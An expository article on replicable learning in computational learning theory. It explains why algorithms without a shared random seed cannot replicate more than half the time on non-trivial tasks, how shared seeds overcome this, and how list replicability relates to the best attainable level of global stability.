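# Replicable learning: the one-half limit on global stability and how shared randomness passes it

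## What does it mean for a learning algorithm to replicate?

Replicable learning is a topic in learning theory, the part of computer science that studies what algorithms can infer from random data and how much data they need. A learning algorithm replicates when two runs on separate data sets from the same source produce exactly the same output. The motive came partly from the empirical sciences. *Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022) opens by reporting that the biotechnology company Amgen could replicate only 6 of 53 landmark studies in haematology and oncology, and that 70% of 1,500 researchers surveyed had tried and failed to replicate someone else's finding. Most remedies concern how people collect and report results. The paper instead treats replication as a property of the algorithm, so that one can prove theorems about it. If the two runs share no random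 bits, no algorithm for a non-trivial task can replicate more than half the time on every data source. If they share a string of random bits, the probability of replication can be made arbitrarily close to one for a wide range of tasks.

Two laboratories each flip the same coin 1,001 times and follow the same procedure. If they report the fraction of heads, their results will usually differ by no more than four percentage points, but for a fair coin they will match exactly only about 1.8% of the time. If they instead report only which side came up more often, they will almost always agree on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. With a fair coin, each laboratory is equally likely to report either side, so they agree half the time. The coarser output helps a great deal for most coins, but the fair coin remains a bad case. Since the laboratories do not know in advance which coin they have,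 theorists judge the procedure by its worst coin, and a replication guarantee in this literature must hold for every distribution under consideration.

"Exactly the same" is meant literally. When the output is a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to every possible input, *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* (Zhang, 2026) requires the two classifiers to agree on every input, including inputs that the data source never produces. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because two spam filters that are each right on 99% of the mail can err on different messages.

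### Samples, tasks and hypothesis classes

A sample S consists of n independent draws from a probability distribution D, and S′ is a second such sample, independent of S. A(S) is the output of algorithm A on S, and A(S; r) is its output when it also uses a string r of random bits.

*The Role of Randomness in Stability* (Hopkins and Moran, 2025) defines a statistical task very generally, as a data domain, an output domain and, for each distribution, a set of accepted outputs. For example, the task may be to estimate a coin's bias to within 0.05. The data are then heads and tails, the outputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the accepted outputs for a coin with heads probability p are the numbers within 0.05 of p. An algorithm solves a task if for every β > 0 there is a sample size at which, whatever the distribution, its output is accepted with probability at least 1 − β. The parameter β is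 called the confidence. At β = 0.01, the coin estimate is off by more than 0.05 with probability at most 1%. Some tasks allow only certain distributions, and the guarantee then covers only those.

Most of the theory is about classification, where each draw is an example consisting of a point x and one of two labels. A hypothesis is a function that predicts the label from x, and its loss is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example. A hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses we compare the learner against. The standard toy example is the class of thresholds. For instance, a rule might call a patient "at risk" if a blood reading reaches some cutoff. Each cutoff defines one hypothesis, and the hypotheses for all possible cutoffs form the class.

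In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in the class has zero loss, as when every patient with a reading of 140 or more is at risk and nobody else is. In the agnostic setting, there may be no perfect hypothesis, and the learner's loss only has to be within α, the accuracy parameter, of the lowest loss in the class. If the best cutoff errs on 12% of patients and α is 0.03, any rule that errs on at most 15% is accurate enough. Each value of α defines one statistical task. A proper learner must return a member of the class, while an improper learner may return any function.

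Two numbers measure the richness of a class. One is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because a cutoff can give a single reading either label, but no cutoff labels the lower of two readings "at risk" and the higher one "safe". When stability is not required, the VC dimension determines how many examples learning needs. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2025) restates the standard bounds: a class of VC dimension d needs on the order of (d + log(1/β))/α² examples in the agnostic setting and (d + log(1/β))/α in the realizable one.

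The Littlestone dimension is defined by a game. In each round, an adversary shows a point, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the true label. Some hypothesis in the class must fit all the labels revealed so far. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. For thresholds with eight possible cutoffs, it is 3. The adversary repeatedly picks a point that splits the remaining cutoffs in half and declares the prediction wrong, which leaves four cutoffs, then two, then one. The Littlestone dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of the class's size. With a continuum of cutoffs the halving never ends, so thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is 1. Because of this gap, they have no replicable learner even though they are easy to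 learn in the ordinary sense.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Coins with heads probabilities 0.5 and 0.6 are at distance 0.1. Taking n independent draws from each distribution multiplies the distance by at most n, so 100 flips of a coin with heads probability 0.5 and 100 flips of a coin with heads probability 0.5001 are within distance 0.01 of each other. For any procedure that works from 100 flips, the probability of a given output therefore differs by at most 0.01 between the two coins.

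### Two definitions of replication

| | Global stability at level η | Replicability with failure rate ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Condition, for every distribution D | Pr[A(S) = A(S′)] ≥ η | Pr[A(S; r) = A(S′; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ |
| Fresh in each run | the sample and any internal random bits | the sample |
| Common to both runs | nothing | the seed r |

The seed is a string of random bits, drawn once, independently of the data, and made public. Both laboratories then run the same program with the same seed. The probability in the right-hand column averages over seeds as well as samples, so a few bad seeds are tolerable. An algorithm that satisfies the left-hand column may also use random bits, but each laboratory then draws its own.

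Neither condition requires accuracy, and without it both are easy to meet. A program that always prints 0.5 replicates perfectly in either sense. A program that ignores the data and prints a number read from the seed has failure rate zero under a shared seed, though it would almost never agree with itself under separate seeds. The definitions are therefore meaningful only for algorithms that also solve a task no constant output can solve. A task is non-trivial, in the sense needed for the one-half limit, if its distributions form a connected family (roughly, any one can be changed into any other without a jump in total variation distance) and no single output lies in the accepted set of every distribution. Estimating a coin's bias to within 0.05 qualifies, because the probability of heads can vary continuously from 0 to 1 and no single number is within 0.05 of every value in that range.

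For a deterministic algorithm there is no seed to share, and the two columns are the same. For a randomized one, sharing the seed never makes agreement less likely. Let q(r, y) be the probability, over samples, that the algorithm returns y when its seed is r. Two runs with the same seed agree with probability equal to the average over r of Σ q(r, y)², summed over all outputs y. Two runs with separate seeds agree with probability Σ (average of q(r, y) over r)². The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so for each y the shared-seed term is at least as large. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove more generally that when an algorithm has some public and some private random bits, making the private bits public never lowers the chance of agreement. Sharing does require recording the seed and distributing it.

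Papers on replicability use the letter ρ in two opposite ways. Impagliazzo and colleagues use it for the probability of failure, as in the table. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and Stability in Learning*, use it for the probability of success, because without a shared seed this probability may have to stay far below one. A "0.01-replicable" algorithm therefore agrees with itself at least 99% of the time under the first convention, but perhaps only 1% of the time under the second. Most recent work uses ρ for failure, including *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) and the paper by Zhang. Below, ρ always means the probability of failure, and η means the level of agreement that an algorithm reaches without shared randomness.

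### Collisions and heavy hitters

An older form of global stability involves only one run. In *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, Bun, Livni and Moran (2020) call an algorithm A globally stable at level η if, for the given distribution, some output h has Pr[A(S) = h] ≥ η. This output, called a heavy hitter, may depend on the distribution but not on the sample S. A learner that chooses from a finite class always has a heavy hitter, by averaging. If it chooses among eight cutoffs, for example, at least one has probability 1/8 or more.

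How does this compare with the chance that two runs collide? Write P(y) for the probability that one run returns y. Two independent runs both return y with probability P(y)², so they collide with probability ΣP(y)², and as Chase and colleagues observe,

max P ≥ ΣP² ≥ (max P)².

The left inequality holds because replacing one of the two factors in each term with the largest value of P cannot decrease the sum, and the remaining factors sum to one. The right inequality holds because the sum contains the square of the largest value and the other terms are not negative. For example, if an algorithm has two outputs, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, two runs collide with probability 0.52, which lies between 0.36 and 0.6. The right-hand bound can be nearly tight. If one output has probability 0.1 and the other 0.9 is scattered over millions of outputs, two runs collide barely more than 1% of the time.

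So a heavy hitter at level η guarantees collisions only at level η², but changing the algorithm can remove this difference between the two forms. Hopkins and Moran prove that for any statistical task the best attainable level is the same in both. Their construction starts from an algorithm with a heavy hitter at level η, runs it on many fresh batches of data and returns the most common result. With enough batches, this result is almost always an output that the original algorithm returns with probability close to η or higher. There are at most about 1/η such outputs, since their probabilities add up to no more than one. Two runs of the new algorithm therefore collide with probability close to η or higher, even in the worst case, where these outputs are equally likely.

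The argument also needs the heavy hitters to be correct, which they are if the original algorithm errs with probability well below η, because an output that appears more often than the algorithm errs cannot be an error. If the new algorithm still uses internal coins, one can remove them by returning, for each sample, the output that is most likely over the coin flips. The new algorithm needs more data as η shrinks, because the number of batches grows. One can therefore use whichever form is convenient when asking which levels are attainable, regardless of how much data they require.

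The left inequality also applies to individual seeds in the shared-seed definition. If no output has probability 0.9 or more under a given seed, two runs with that seed disagree more than 10% of the time. If more than a tenth of all seeds were like this, the overall failure rate would exceed 1%. A failure rate of 1% therefore implies that at least nine in ten seeds have an output, possibly a different one for each seed, that appears with probability at least 0.9. Conversely, if 95% of seeds have an output of probability at least 0.98, two runs that share a random seed disagree with probability at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.09. Impagliazzo and colleagues use this to show that their definition and a two-parameter version, with one number for the seeds and one for the samples, differ only by polynomial factors.

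### Where the definitions came from

Bun and colleagues used global stability as an intermediate step in proving that every class with finite Littlestone dimension has a differentially private learner, meaning one whose output distribution barely changes when one person's data changes. They first built a learner with a heavy hitter, then ran it on many batches and used a private method to pick a hypothesis that kept recurring. The stability is called "global" because it concerns replacing the whole sample, whereas privacy concerns changing a single example.

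A minute η was enough for their purpose, and the η they obtained is doubly exponentially small in the Littlestone dimension. That is too small to count as replication in the laboratory sense, but even a small η can bound the loss of the recurring hypothesis. Suppose a learner always fits its sample perfectly and h is a heavy hitter with loss λ. The learner returns h only on samples consistent with h, and a sample of n examples is consistent with h with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ. So η ≤ (1 − λ)ⁿ, which gives λ ≤ ln(1/η)/n. With η = 0.01 and n = 1,000, h errs on less than half a percent of the data.

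Two lines of work introduced the shared seed in 2021. In one, *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling*, Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi (2021) studied privacy for users who each contribute many examples. They wanted every user to arrive at the same hypothesis, but the globally stable learners known at the time would output the common hypothesis so rarely that finding it would take a number of users exponential in the Littlestone dimension. So they let the users share a seed of random bits. They called the resulting property pseudo-global stability, which means that for most seeds r, there is an accurate hypothesis that the learner returns with high probability when run with seed r.

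Impagliazzo and colleagues arrived at essentially the same property independently, as both groups acknowledge, and presented part of their results at a workshop in 2021. They had in mind both the replication crisis and pseudodeterministic algorithms, which return the same answer on the same input nearly every time, even though their coin flips vary. Replicable learning instead fixes the coin flips and varies the data. The two groups' definitions are equivalent up to polynomial factors in their parameters.

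The 2022 paper calls the property "reproducibility", which has confused readers since. In a footnote on the first page, the researchers regret the choice because it conflicts with guidance on the two words from the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing. Chase and colleagues define reproducibility as applying the same methods to the same data, and replicability as applying them to new data. For example, rerunning a colleague's code on the original file tests reproducibility, while repeating the study with new patients tests replicability. The researchers behind the 2022 paper switched to "replicability" in their later work, and the algorithms they first called "reproducible" are now called replicable.

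Chase and colleagues then returned to the definition without a seed and treated it as a goal in itself, because distant laboratories may be unable to use the same random bits, and often nobody has recorded them. They asked whether an algorithm that returns the same predictor 1% of the time can be boosted into one that does so 99% of the time, and showed that in general it cannot.

Later papers sometimes reverse the order in which the shared seed and the one-half limit appeared. Hopkins and Moran present the seed as a response to the fact that global stability can never pass one half on a non-trivial task. They credit this limit to the 2023 paper of Chase and colleagues, which appeared after the seed was already in use, but they correct themselves in a footnote, noting that only a special case was known at the time. Hopkins and colleagues identify one such case, estimating the bias of a coin,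 and trace it to the 2022 paper. Ghazi and colleagues had also stated a similar limit without including the argument. In their conclusion, they ask whether every class with finite Littlestone dimension has a learner whose global stability stays above some fixed constant, and remark that it is "not hard to show" that no constant above one half will work.

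## Why can no algorithm without a shared seed replicate more than half the time?

The two laboratories that report which side of a coin came up more often have trouble agreeing only when the coin is close to fair. Suppose the coin's bias, meaning its probability of heads, is guaranteed to be either at most 0.4 or at least 0.6, and each laboratory has to report "low" or "high". At a bias of 0.6, a majority vote over 101 flips gives "high" about 98% of the time, so the two laboratories agree about 96% of the time. With 1,001 flips, they would disagree less than once in a billion attempts. Under this guarantee, more flips can bring the probability of replication as close to 1 as anyone likes without a shared seed.

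A stricter version of the problem keeps the two reports but requires agreement at every bias, including those between 0.4 and 0.6, where either report counts as correct. Impagliazzo and colleagues study this version because a general-purpose replicable procedure has no guarantee about its data. The table gives the probability that two majority votes agree.

| Bias of the coin | 101 flips | 10,001 flips |
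|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 96% |
| 0.55 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 96% | over 99.9% |

Using a hundred times as many flips makes the bad region about ten times narrower, but at a bias of exactly 0.5 the two votes still match only half the time.

No cleverer rule avoids this. For a given number of heads, every order of heads and tails is equally likely, so any rule for n flips comes down to n + 1 numbers a₀, …, aₙ, where aⱼ is the probability of reporting "high" after j heads. At bias p the rule reports "high" with probability

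Acc(p) = Σ aⱼ · C(n, j) · pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where the sum runs over j from 0 to n and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j flips out of n. This is a polynomial in p, so it has no jumps. For an accurate rule it is close to 0 at a bias of 0.4 and close to 1 at 0.6, so somewhere in between it equals exactly 1/2. At that bias, two runs agree half the time.

Impagliazzo and colleagues also show how wide the bad region must be. For biases between 1/4 and 3/4, the slope of Acc is at most six times the standard deviation of the number of heads, and so at most 3√n. Acc therefore rises from 1/3 to 2/3 over a stretch of biases at least 1/(9√n) wide, where two runs disagree more than 4/9 of the time. For the majority vote, the stretch is about 0.043 wide with 101 flips and 0.0043 with 10,001.

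The limit still holds if the laboratories may also report "too close to call". The probability of "low" falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the bias rises, so at some bias it is exactly 1/2. At that bias, two runs both report "low" with probability 1/4 and agree on one of the other reports with probability at most 1/4, so they agree at most half the time. The extra report changes the bias at which this happens and may well create a second such bias.

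### The proof for general tasks

Dixon, Pavan and colleagues (2023) give a similar argument for estimating a coin's bias in *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning*. Suppose a procedure flips a coin 100 times and, for every coin, has a favoured estimate that is within 0.05 of the true bias and that it returns with probability at least 2/3. Now suppose there are 201 coins with biases 0.400, 0.401 and so on up to 0.600. The distributions of 100 flips from neighbouring coins are within total variation distance 0.1 of each other, so the favoured estimate for one coin appears on the next with probability at least 2/3 − 0.1, or about 0.57. Two different outputs can't both have probability above 1/2, so neighbouring coins must have the same favoured estimate. Repeating this step 200 times shows that the coins at 0.4 and 0.6 also share a favoured estimate, which is impossible because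 no number is within 0.05 of both.

The same argument works with any probability above 1/2 in place of 2/3. If the procedure returns its most likely estimate with probability at least 1/2 + γ, the argument holds for any spacing below γ/n, where n is the number of flips. It fails at one half, where two outputs can be equally likely.

The general theorem replaces the row of coins with a connected family of distributions. A division of a family into two non-empty parts is clean if, for every distribution in the family, all members within some positive total variation distance of it are in the same part. A family is connected if it has no clean division. Any family in which a continuous path joins every two members is connected.

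Suppose a task is defined on a connected family of distributions, and no single output is correct on all of them. If an algorithm's output is correct with probability at least 1/2 on each distribution, then for every sample size n, the family contains a distribution on which two independent runs agree with probability at most 1/2. The proof has five steps.

1. Write P_D(y) for the probability that the algorithm returns y when its sample comes from D. If D and D′ are at distance δ, their samples of size n are at distance at most nδ, so P_D(y) and P_D′(y) differ by at most nδ.

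2. Suppose, for contradiction, that two runs agree with probability above 1/2 on every distribution. The probability of agreement is never larger than the probability of the most likely output, so on each D some output has probability above 1/2. There can be only one such output. Call it h_D.

3. Let P_D(h_D) = 1/2 + γ. By step 1, h_D still has probability above 1/2 on every distribution closer to D than γ/n. All those distributions therefore have the same favoured output as D.

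4. Choose any D₀ in the family. Put the distributions that have the same favoured output as D₀ in one part and the rest in another. By step 3 every distribution has a margin within which all members belong to its own part. If both parts had members, this would be a clean division, which a connected family doesn't have. Every distribution therefore has the same favoured output, h.

5. On every distribution, h has probability above 1/2, while all the wrong outputs together have probability at most 1/2. So h cannot be wrong on any of them. This contradicts the assumption that no single output is accepted everywhere.

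The argument still holds if the excess γ shrinks towards zero across the family, because step 3 needs only some positive margin around each distribution, however small. It also holds for any sample size fixed before the distribution is chosen. More data shrink the margins and may change which distribution is bad, but for every sample size there is a distribution on which the algorithm replicates at most half the time.

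### Which tasks count as non-trivial?

The definition requires a connected family because, if the family has separate parts, an algorithm may be able to identify which part its data came from and return an output that suits it. The majority vote avoids the limit this way when it doesn't have to replicate on coins with biases between 0.4 and 0.6. The limit still applies if a connected part of the family is non-trivial on its own. For example, it applies to estimating the bias to within 0.05 even if every coin has a bias below 0.4 or above 0.6, because no single estimate is within 0.05 of every bias from 0 to 0.4.

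Ruling out a guaranteed level of agreement above one half requires slightly less than connectedness. The set of coins with rational bias is not connected, because any irrational number between 0 and 1 splits it in two. But a chain of such coins with arbitrarily small steps joins any two of them, and the argument of Dixon and colleagues requires only such chains. On these coins, an algorithm might avoid the exact bias at which its agreement drops to one half, but its agreement will still come arbitrarily close to one half on nearby coins.

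Hopkins and Moran give a condition that is often easier to check. It requires the family to contain two distributions that share no accepted output and are joined by a continuous path inside the family. A correct algorithm must give different outputs at the two ends, so somewhere along the path it must switch, and there it fails to replicate. The theorem therefore applies to every task that meets this condition.

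The converse is false, because the one-half limit can apply even when no two distributions meet Hopkins and Moran's condition. Suppose a three-sided die has unknown probabilities, and the task is to name a face that comes up at most 90% of the time. Only one face of a die can come up more often than that, so two dice together rule out at most two faces. Every pair of dice therefore has an accepted answer in common, and no two distributions meet the condition. But for each face there is a die that rules it out, so no single answer is accepted for all dice. Since the dice also form a connected family, the one-half limit applies.

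### Classification

For classifiers, the limit holds if two hypotheses disagree on one point and agree on another. Suppose one rule calls a patient "at risk" if a blood reading is at least 140, and another does so if it is at least 150. Both rules call a reading of 160 "at risk", but only the first calls 145 "at risk". Chase and colleagues use a family of distributions, one for each number t between −1 and 1. In this example, a fraction |t| of patients have a reading of 145, and the rest have a reading of 160 and are at risk. The patients at 145 are at risk if t is positive and safe if t is negative. The cutoff of 140 fits the data perfectly when t ≥ 0, and the cutoff of 150 does so when t ≤ 0, so all these distributions are realizable. The distributions for t and s are within total variation distance |t − s| of each other.

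Let g(t) be the probability that the learner returns a classifier that labels 145 "at risk". By step 1 of the proof, g is continuous. At t = −1 every patient has a reading of 145 and is safe, so an accurate learner must have g close to 0. At t = 1 it must have g close to 1. By the intermediate value theorem, g(t) = 1/2 for some t. Two classifiers can be identical only if they give 145 the same label, and at this t two runs do so exactly half the time. The learner, even if it is improper, can therefore replicate with probability at most 1/2.

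For example, a learner might label 145 "at risk" unless its sample contains a safe patient with that reading. With 100 examples, its bad case is a population in which about 0.7% of patients have a reading of 145 and are safe. Half of all samples contain no such patient, so half of the runs label 145 "at risk". The learner is still accurate, because it errs on at most 0.7% of patients whichever way it labels 145. Requiring several safe patients at 145 before the label changes would only move the bad case to a larger fraction of such patients.

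In the realizable setting, the one-half limit applies to every hypothesis class except those with a single hypothesis and those consisting of a hypothesis and its complement, which gives the opposite label at every point. The argument needs two hypotheses that agree at one point and disagree at another. Two different hypotheses always disagree somewhere, so a pair is unsuitable only if they agree nowhere, which makes them complements. Since each hypothesis has just one complement, any class of three or more contains a suitable pair.

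The one-half limit does not apply to a class with a single hypothesis or to a class of two complementary hypotheses. With a single hypothesis, the learner returns it without looking at the data. With a complementary pair, such as the thresholds on a single point that is either "at risk" or "safe", the learner can identify the correct one from a single labelled example, so two runs always agree. No continuous path connects the distributions that fit one hypothesis to those that fit the other, because the two kinds share no labelled examples and are therefore at the maximum distance of 1. Chase and colleagues therefore start their lower bound at three thresholds on two points, where the intermediate value theorem applies.

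In the agnostic setting, the limit also applies to the complementary pair. Suppose every patient has the same reading and a fraction p of them are at risk. One hypothesis labels this reading "at risk" and has loss 1 − p, while its complement labels it "safe" and has loss p. If the accuracy parameter α is 0.2, "at risk" is an acceptable label when p is at least 0.4, and "safe" is acceptable when p is at most 0.6. This is the coin problem from the start of the section, except that the learner must now replicate at every p, because an agnostic learner has to handle every distribution. The same construction works for any class with two different hypotheses, because they must disagree at some point, so only a class with a single hypothesis is exempt from the limit.

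Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues (2023) observe in *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* that the best level of global stability can never be higher in the agnostic setting than in the realizable one, because an agnostic learner must also handle the realizable distributions. For a complementary pair, the best level drops from 1 in the realizable setting to 1/2 in the agnostic setting.

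Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces*, state the limit for "any nontrivial concept class" and credit it to Bun and colleagues, whose theorems concern levels far below one half. Chase and colleagues prove a more general bound, and the disputed reading is its simplest case. With more disputed points, the limit can fall below one half. *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* (2026) proves that no learner for a class of VC dimension d, at any error below 1/2, can almost always choose its output from a list of fewer than d hypotheses.

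### Private coins and the two forms of global stability

The proof still holds if the algorithm flips its own coins, because P_D(y) is then an average over those coins as well as over the sample, and it changes just as smoothly with D. In practice, private randomness often makes replication less likely. Suppose each laboratory flips the coin 101 times and adds its own random whole number between −10 and 10 to the number of heads before taking the majority. At a bias of 0.5 they still agree half the time, but at 0.6 their agreement falls from 96% to a little over 80%. A shared seed helps because both laboratories would add the same random number, which moves their cutoffs together.

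The laboratories can't exceed this limit by extracting random bits from their data. Each laboratory has its own flips, so the extracted bits are as independent as private coins. Hopkins and Moran note that for most natural problems, at least one *shared* random bit is necessary to replicate more than half the time.

Publishing a fixed seed in advance does not help either. Once the seed is fixed, the program is deterministic, so by the theorem there is a distribution on which two runs agree at most half the time. This distribution may be different for another seed. The definition of replicability avoids the problem by fixing the distribution first and then averaging over seeds. Anyone who wants the guarantee for every distribution must therefore draw the seed at random, independently of the data source, which may rule out a string that everybody has used for years.

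The limit also holds for both forms of global stability. The proof assumes that two runs agree with probability above 1/2, but it uses this only to show that each distribution has a heavy hitter, an output with probability above 1/2. If we assume the heavy hitter exists instead, the rest of the proof is the same.

Some definitions, including the one Blondal and colleagues use, require only the heavy hitter to be accurate and allow the learner to return poor hypotheses the rest of the time. The one-half limit still applies under these definitions. Step 5 requires the algorithm to be correct at least half the time only to show that h is an accepted output, which these definitions already assume.

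### How close to one half can an algorithm come?

For the coin with two possible reports, the majority vote reaches the one-half limit exactly. If the vote reports "high" with probability a, two runs agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is never less than 1/2. The same bound holds for any algorithm with only two possible outputs, so the difficulty with richer tasks is keeping the number of likely outputs down to two.

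To estimate a coin's bias to within ε, Dixon and colleagues first estimate it to within ε/2 and then round to the nearest multiple of ε. The two errors add up to at most ε. The initial estimates almost always fall in an interval of length ε around the true bias, which contains at most one point where the rounding switches, so almost all runs return one of two values. For ε = 0.05, about 4,240 flips keep the initial estimate within 0.025 of the true bias with probability 99%. Two runs then agree at least 49% of the time on every coin, and more flips bring this guarantee arbitrarily close to 50%. A coin with bias 0.525 is among the worst cases, because half of the runs round to 0.50 and half to 0.55. For a coin with bias 0.50, almost every run returns 0.50.

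Thresholds on a finite set of points also allow levels arbitrarily close to one half. The learner of Chase and colleagues tries the cutoffs from lowest to highest and returns the first whose error on the sample is below a small allowance, which increases slightly from each cutoff to the next. As the cutoff rises towards the correct one, its true error never increases, so it crosses the rising allowance only once. With enough data, sampling noise can shift the result between two neighbouring cutoffs, but almost never further. If the allowance were fixed, several neighbouring cutoffs could have a true error exactly equal to it, and the learner might return any of them.

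### Worst cases and exact equality

The theorem guarantees that a bad distribution exists, not that it is common. If a coin's bias were uniformly random between 0 and 1, two majority votes, each over 10,001 fresh flips of that coin, would agree about 99.4% of the time. The bad distribution also depends on the algorithm. If a laboratory flips a coin 101 times and reports "high" from 46 heads upwards, rather than from 51, its results are least replicable at a bias near 0.45 instead of 0.5. Someone who knows which biases are rare in practice can set the threshold near one of them.

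Even on typical data, exact replication can be rare when an algorithm has many switching points. When the rounding procedure uses 4,240 flips of a coin with a uniformly random bias, two runs disagree about 14% of the time, because the bias can fall near any of the 20 switching points between 0 and 1. If the laboratories estimate 20 such coins with independent biases, all 20 results match only about 5% of the time.

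The theorem also depends on requiring identical outputs. When two runs disagree on a bad distribution, both may be right, and their answers may be close. The estimates 0.50 and 0.55 are both within 0.05 of a bias of 0.525, and in the example with 100 patients, the choice of label for a reading of 145 affects only 0.7% of the population. If the laboratories' estimates only had to be close to each other, each laboratory could report its fraction of heads without a seed. Hopkins and colleagues confirm that estimating an average needs no shared randomness under such a relaxed definition. But they also prove that agnostic learning still requires it, even when the two classifiers may differ on a small fraction of the data.

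## If one output cannot dominate, how short a list will do?

Two laboratories that round their estimates of a coin's bias may agree only half the time, but almost every run returns one of two values, both accurate. List replicability measures this weaker consistency by counting the outputs that account for nearly every run.

An algorithm for a statistical task is list replicable with list length L if, for every δ > 0, there is a sample size n at which every distribution D has a list of at most L accepted outputs with

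Pr[A(S) is in the list for D] ≥ 1 − δ.

The list may depend on D, but not on the sample or the algorithm's random bits. L must be the same for every δ, so more data must make outputs outside the list rarer without making the list longer. The list replicability number, LR, is the smallest L that any algorithm for the task can achieve, or infinity if no finite L works. For estimating a coin's bias to within 0.05, LR is 2. Rounding achieves a list of two, and a list of one would mean that for every coin, some output has probability above one half, which the one-half limit rules out. For a hypothesis class, each accuracy parameter α defines a separate task, and the LR of the class is the largest value over all α.

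Chase and colleagues and Dixon and colleagues introduced list replicability independently in 2023. Dixon and colleagues treat list length as the degree to which an algorithm fails to replicate. They took the idea from work on randomized algorithms that receive a fixed input instead of a random sample. In *Multi-pseudodeterministic algorithms* (2025, revised from a 2019 paper), Goldreich allows such an algorithm up to m "canonical" answers per input. His example is approximating the average of a function over all 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Sampling and rounding gives one of two answers, using a number of queries that doesn't depend on n, but any algorithm with a single canonical answer needs exponentially many queries. In the learning version, no amount of data is enough for a single answer.

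### What others can do with a list

Chase and colleagues compare the move from one output to a list with list decoding, a technique for correcting errors in transmitted messages. Suppose a sender transmits one of the words 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011, any two of which differ in at least three places. If noise flips at most one bit, the receiver can always identify the word. If noise can flip two bits, a received 00100 could have started as 00000, 11100 or 00111, so the receiver can only narrow the four words to a list of three.

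Unlike a list decoder, which returns the whole list, a list-replicable learner returns one member and need not identify the others. Goldreich also studies a version closer to list decoding, which the computer scientist Salil Vadhan suggested to him. In that version, the algorithm returns up to m valid answers, and one particular answer is almost always among them, although the rest may change from run to run. Each kind of algorithm can be converted into the other with the same m, though the conversion takes extra runs.

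A laboratory that knows its list can publish it, and others can then test the claim on fresh data. If the list contained the output less than 99% of the time, the probability that 300 independent reruns would all give outputs on the list would be below 5%, so 300 successes are good evidence that the list is at least that reliable. If a laboratory instead publishes a single output that recurs 1% of the time, a rerun that gives a different result is almost no evidence about the claim. The test assumes that everyone samples from the same source, so frequent misses could mean either that the list was wrong or that the second laboratory's patients differ from the first's.

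### Why the best level of global stability is 1/LR

Chase and colleagues prove that the best level of global stability for a class is exactly 1/LR. One half of the proof is a pigeonhole argument. If the output lies in a list of L outputs with probability at least 1 − δ, some member of the list has probability at least (1 − δ)/L. Since δ can be as small as we like, the algorithm reaches every level below 1/L. It may never reach 1/L itself, because at any sample size a few runs may fall outside the list, so "best level" means the limit that algorithms can approach.

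The other half turns a learner with a heavy hitter into one with a short list. Suppose that for every realizable distribution there is a hypothesis with loss at most 3% that the learner returns with probability at least 0.31. The learner's other outputs may be poor. The new learner works as follows.

1. Run the original learner on 3,600 fresh batches of data.
2. Keep every hypothesis that it returned on at least 28% of the batches.
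3. Measure the loss of these hypotheses on 14,300 further examples, and discard any hypothesis that errs on more than 4.5% of them.
4. Return any survivor, or a fixed default if there is none.

The cutoff of 28% lies halfway between 25% and 31%. If the frequencies are within three percentage points of the true probabilities, the heavy hitter passes the cutoff, and every hypothesis that passes has probability above 25%. At most three hypotheses can then pass, since the probabilities of four would add up to more than 100%.

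The original learner may have millions of rare outputs, and one might pass by luck. Goldreich deals with the same difficulty by grouping. The outputs with probability 0.25 or less have a total probability of at most 0.69. We can pack them into groups with a total of at most 0.25 each, merging any two groups that still fit together. At most five groups remain, because six would make three pairs, each with a total above 0.25, which would add up to more than 0.69. A rare output can reach 28% only if its whole group does. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, each group has at most a 0.16% chance of reaching 28%, and the heavy hitter has at most the same chance of falling short of it. The chance that any of these six events happens is below 1%.

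The test in step 3 is needed because a frequent hypothesis may still have a high loss. At most three hypotheses can each appear on 28% of the batches, so 14,300 examples are enough to measure all their losses to within 1.5 percentage points with probability 99%. With that accuracy, the heavy hitter passes the test, and every hypothesis that passes has a true loss of at most 6%.

So with probability at least 98%, the new learner returns a hypothesis with loss at most 6% that the original learner returns with probability above 0.25. There are at most three such hypotheses, and they depend only on the distribution. More batches and more test examples bring the 98% as close to 100% as desired, so by the pigeonhole count, the new learner has a heavy hitter at a level arbitrarily close to 1/3, compared with the 0.31 guaranteed by the original. For a general η, the list length L is 1/η rounded down,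 and the cutoff is halfway between η and 1/(L + 1).

The construction doubles the permitted loss, from 3% to 6%. Blondal and colleagues track this loss more carefully in their paper on halfspaces. The pigeonhole direction loses no accuracy, but in their version of the other direction the original learner has to be three times as accurate as the new one. The identity is still exact for the class as a whole, because the class's LR and its best stability level both cover every α, however small. Chase and colleagues point out in their later paper with Chornomaz that the identity also holds in the agnostic setting, by the same proof.

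### Which levels are possible?

Since LR is a whole number or infinite, the best level of a class can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, or zero. Chase and colleagues describe this as a weak form of boosting. If a class has a learner at level 0.31, it also has learners at every level below 1/3, and if it has one at level 0.34, it has learners at every level below 1/2. A learner at level 0.51 would imply a list of one and so a best level of 1. The one-half limit is therefore equivalent to LR being at least 2 for every non-trivial task.

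In general, the improvement cannot go beyond the next such fraction. For any positive level of agreement, Chase and colleagues find a class whose best level is lower but not zero, so more data cannot always raise agreement from 1% to 99%.

When LR is 3, no algorithm can keep the probability of its most frequent output above 1/3 by a fixed margin on every distribution. An algorithm with the shortest possible list, three outputs, must therefore return each of them about a third of the time on some distributions. On others it may return the same output in nearly every run, as the rounding procedure does for a coin with bias 0.50.

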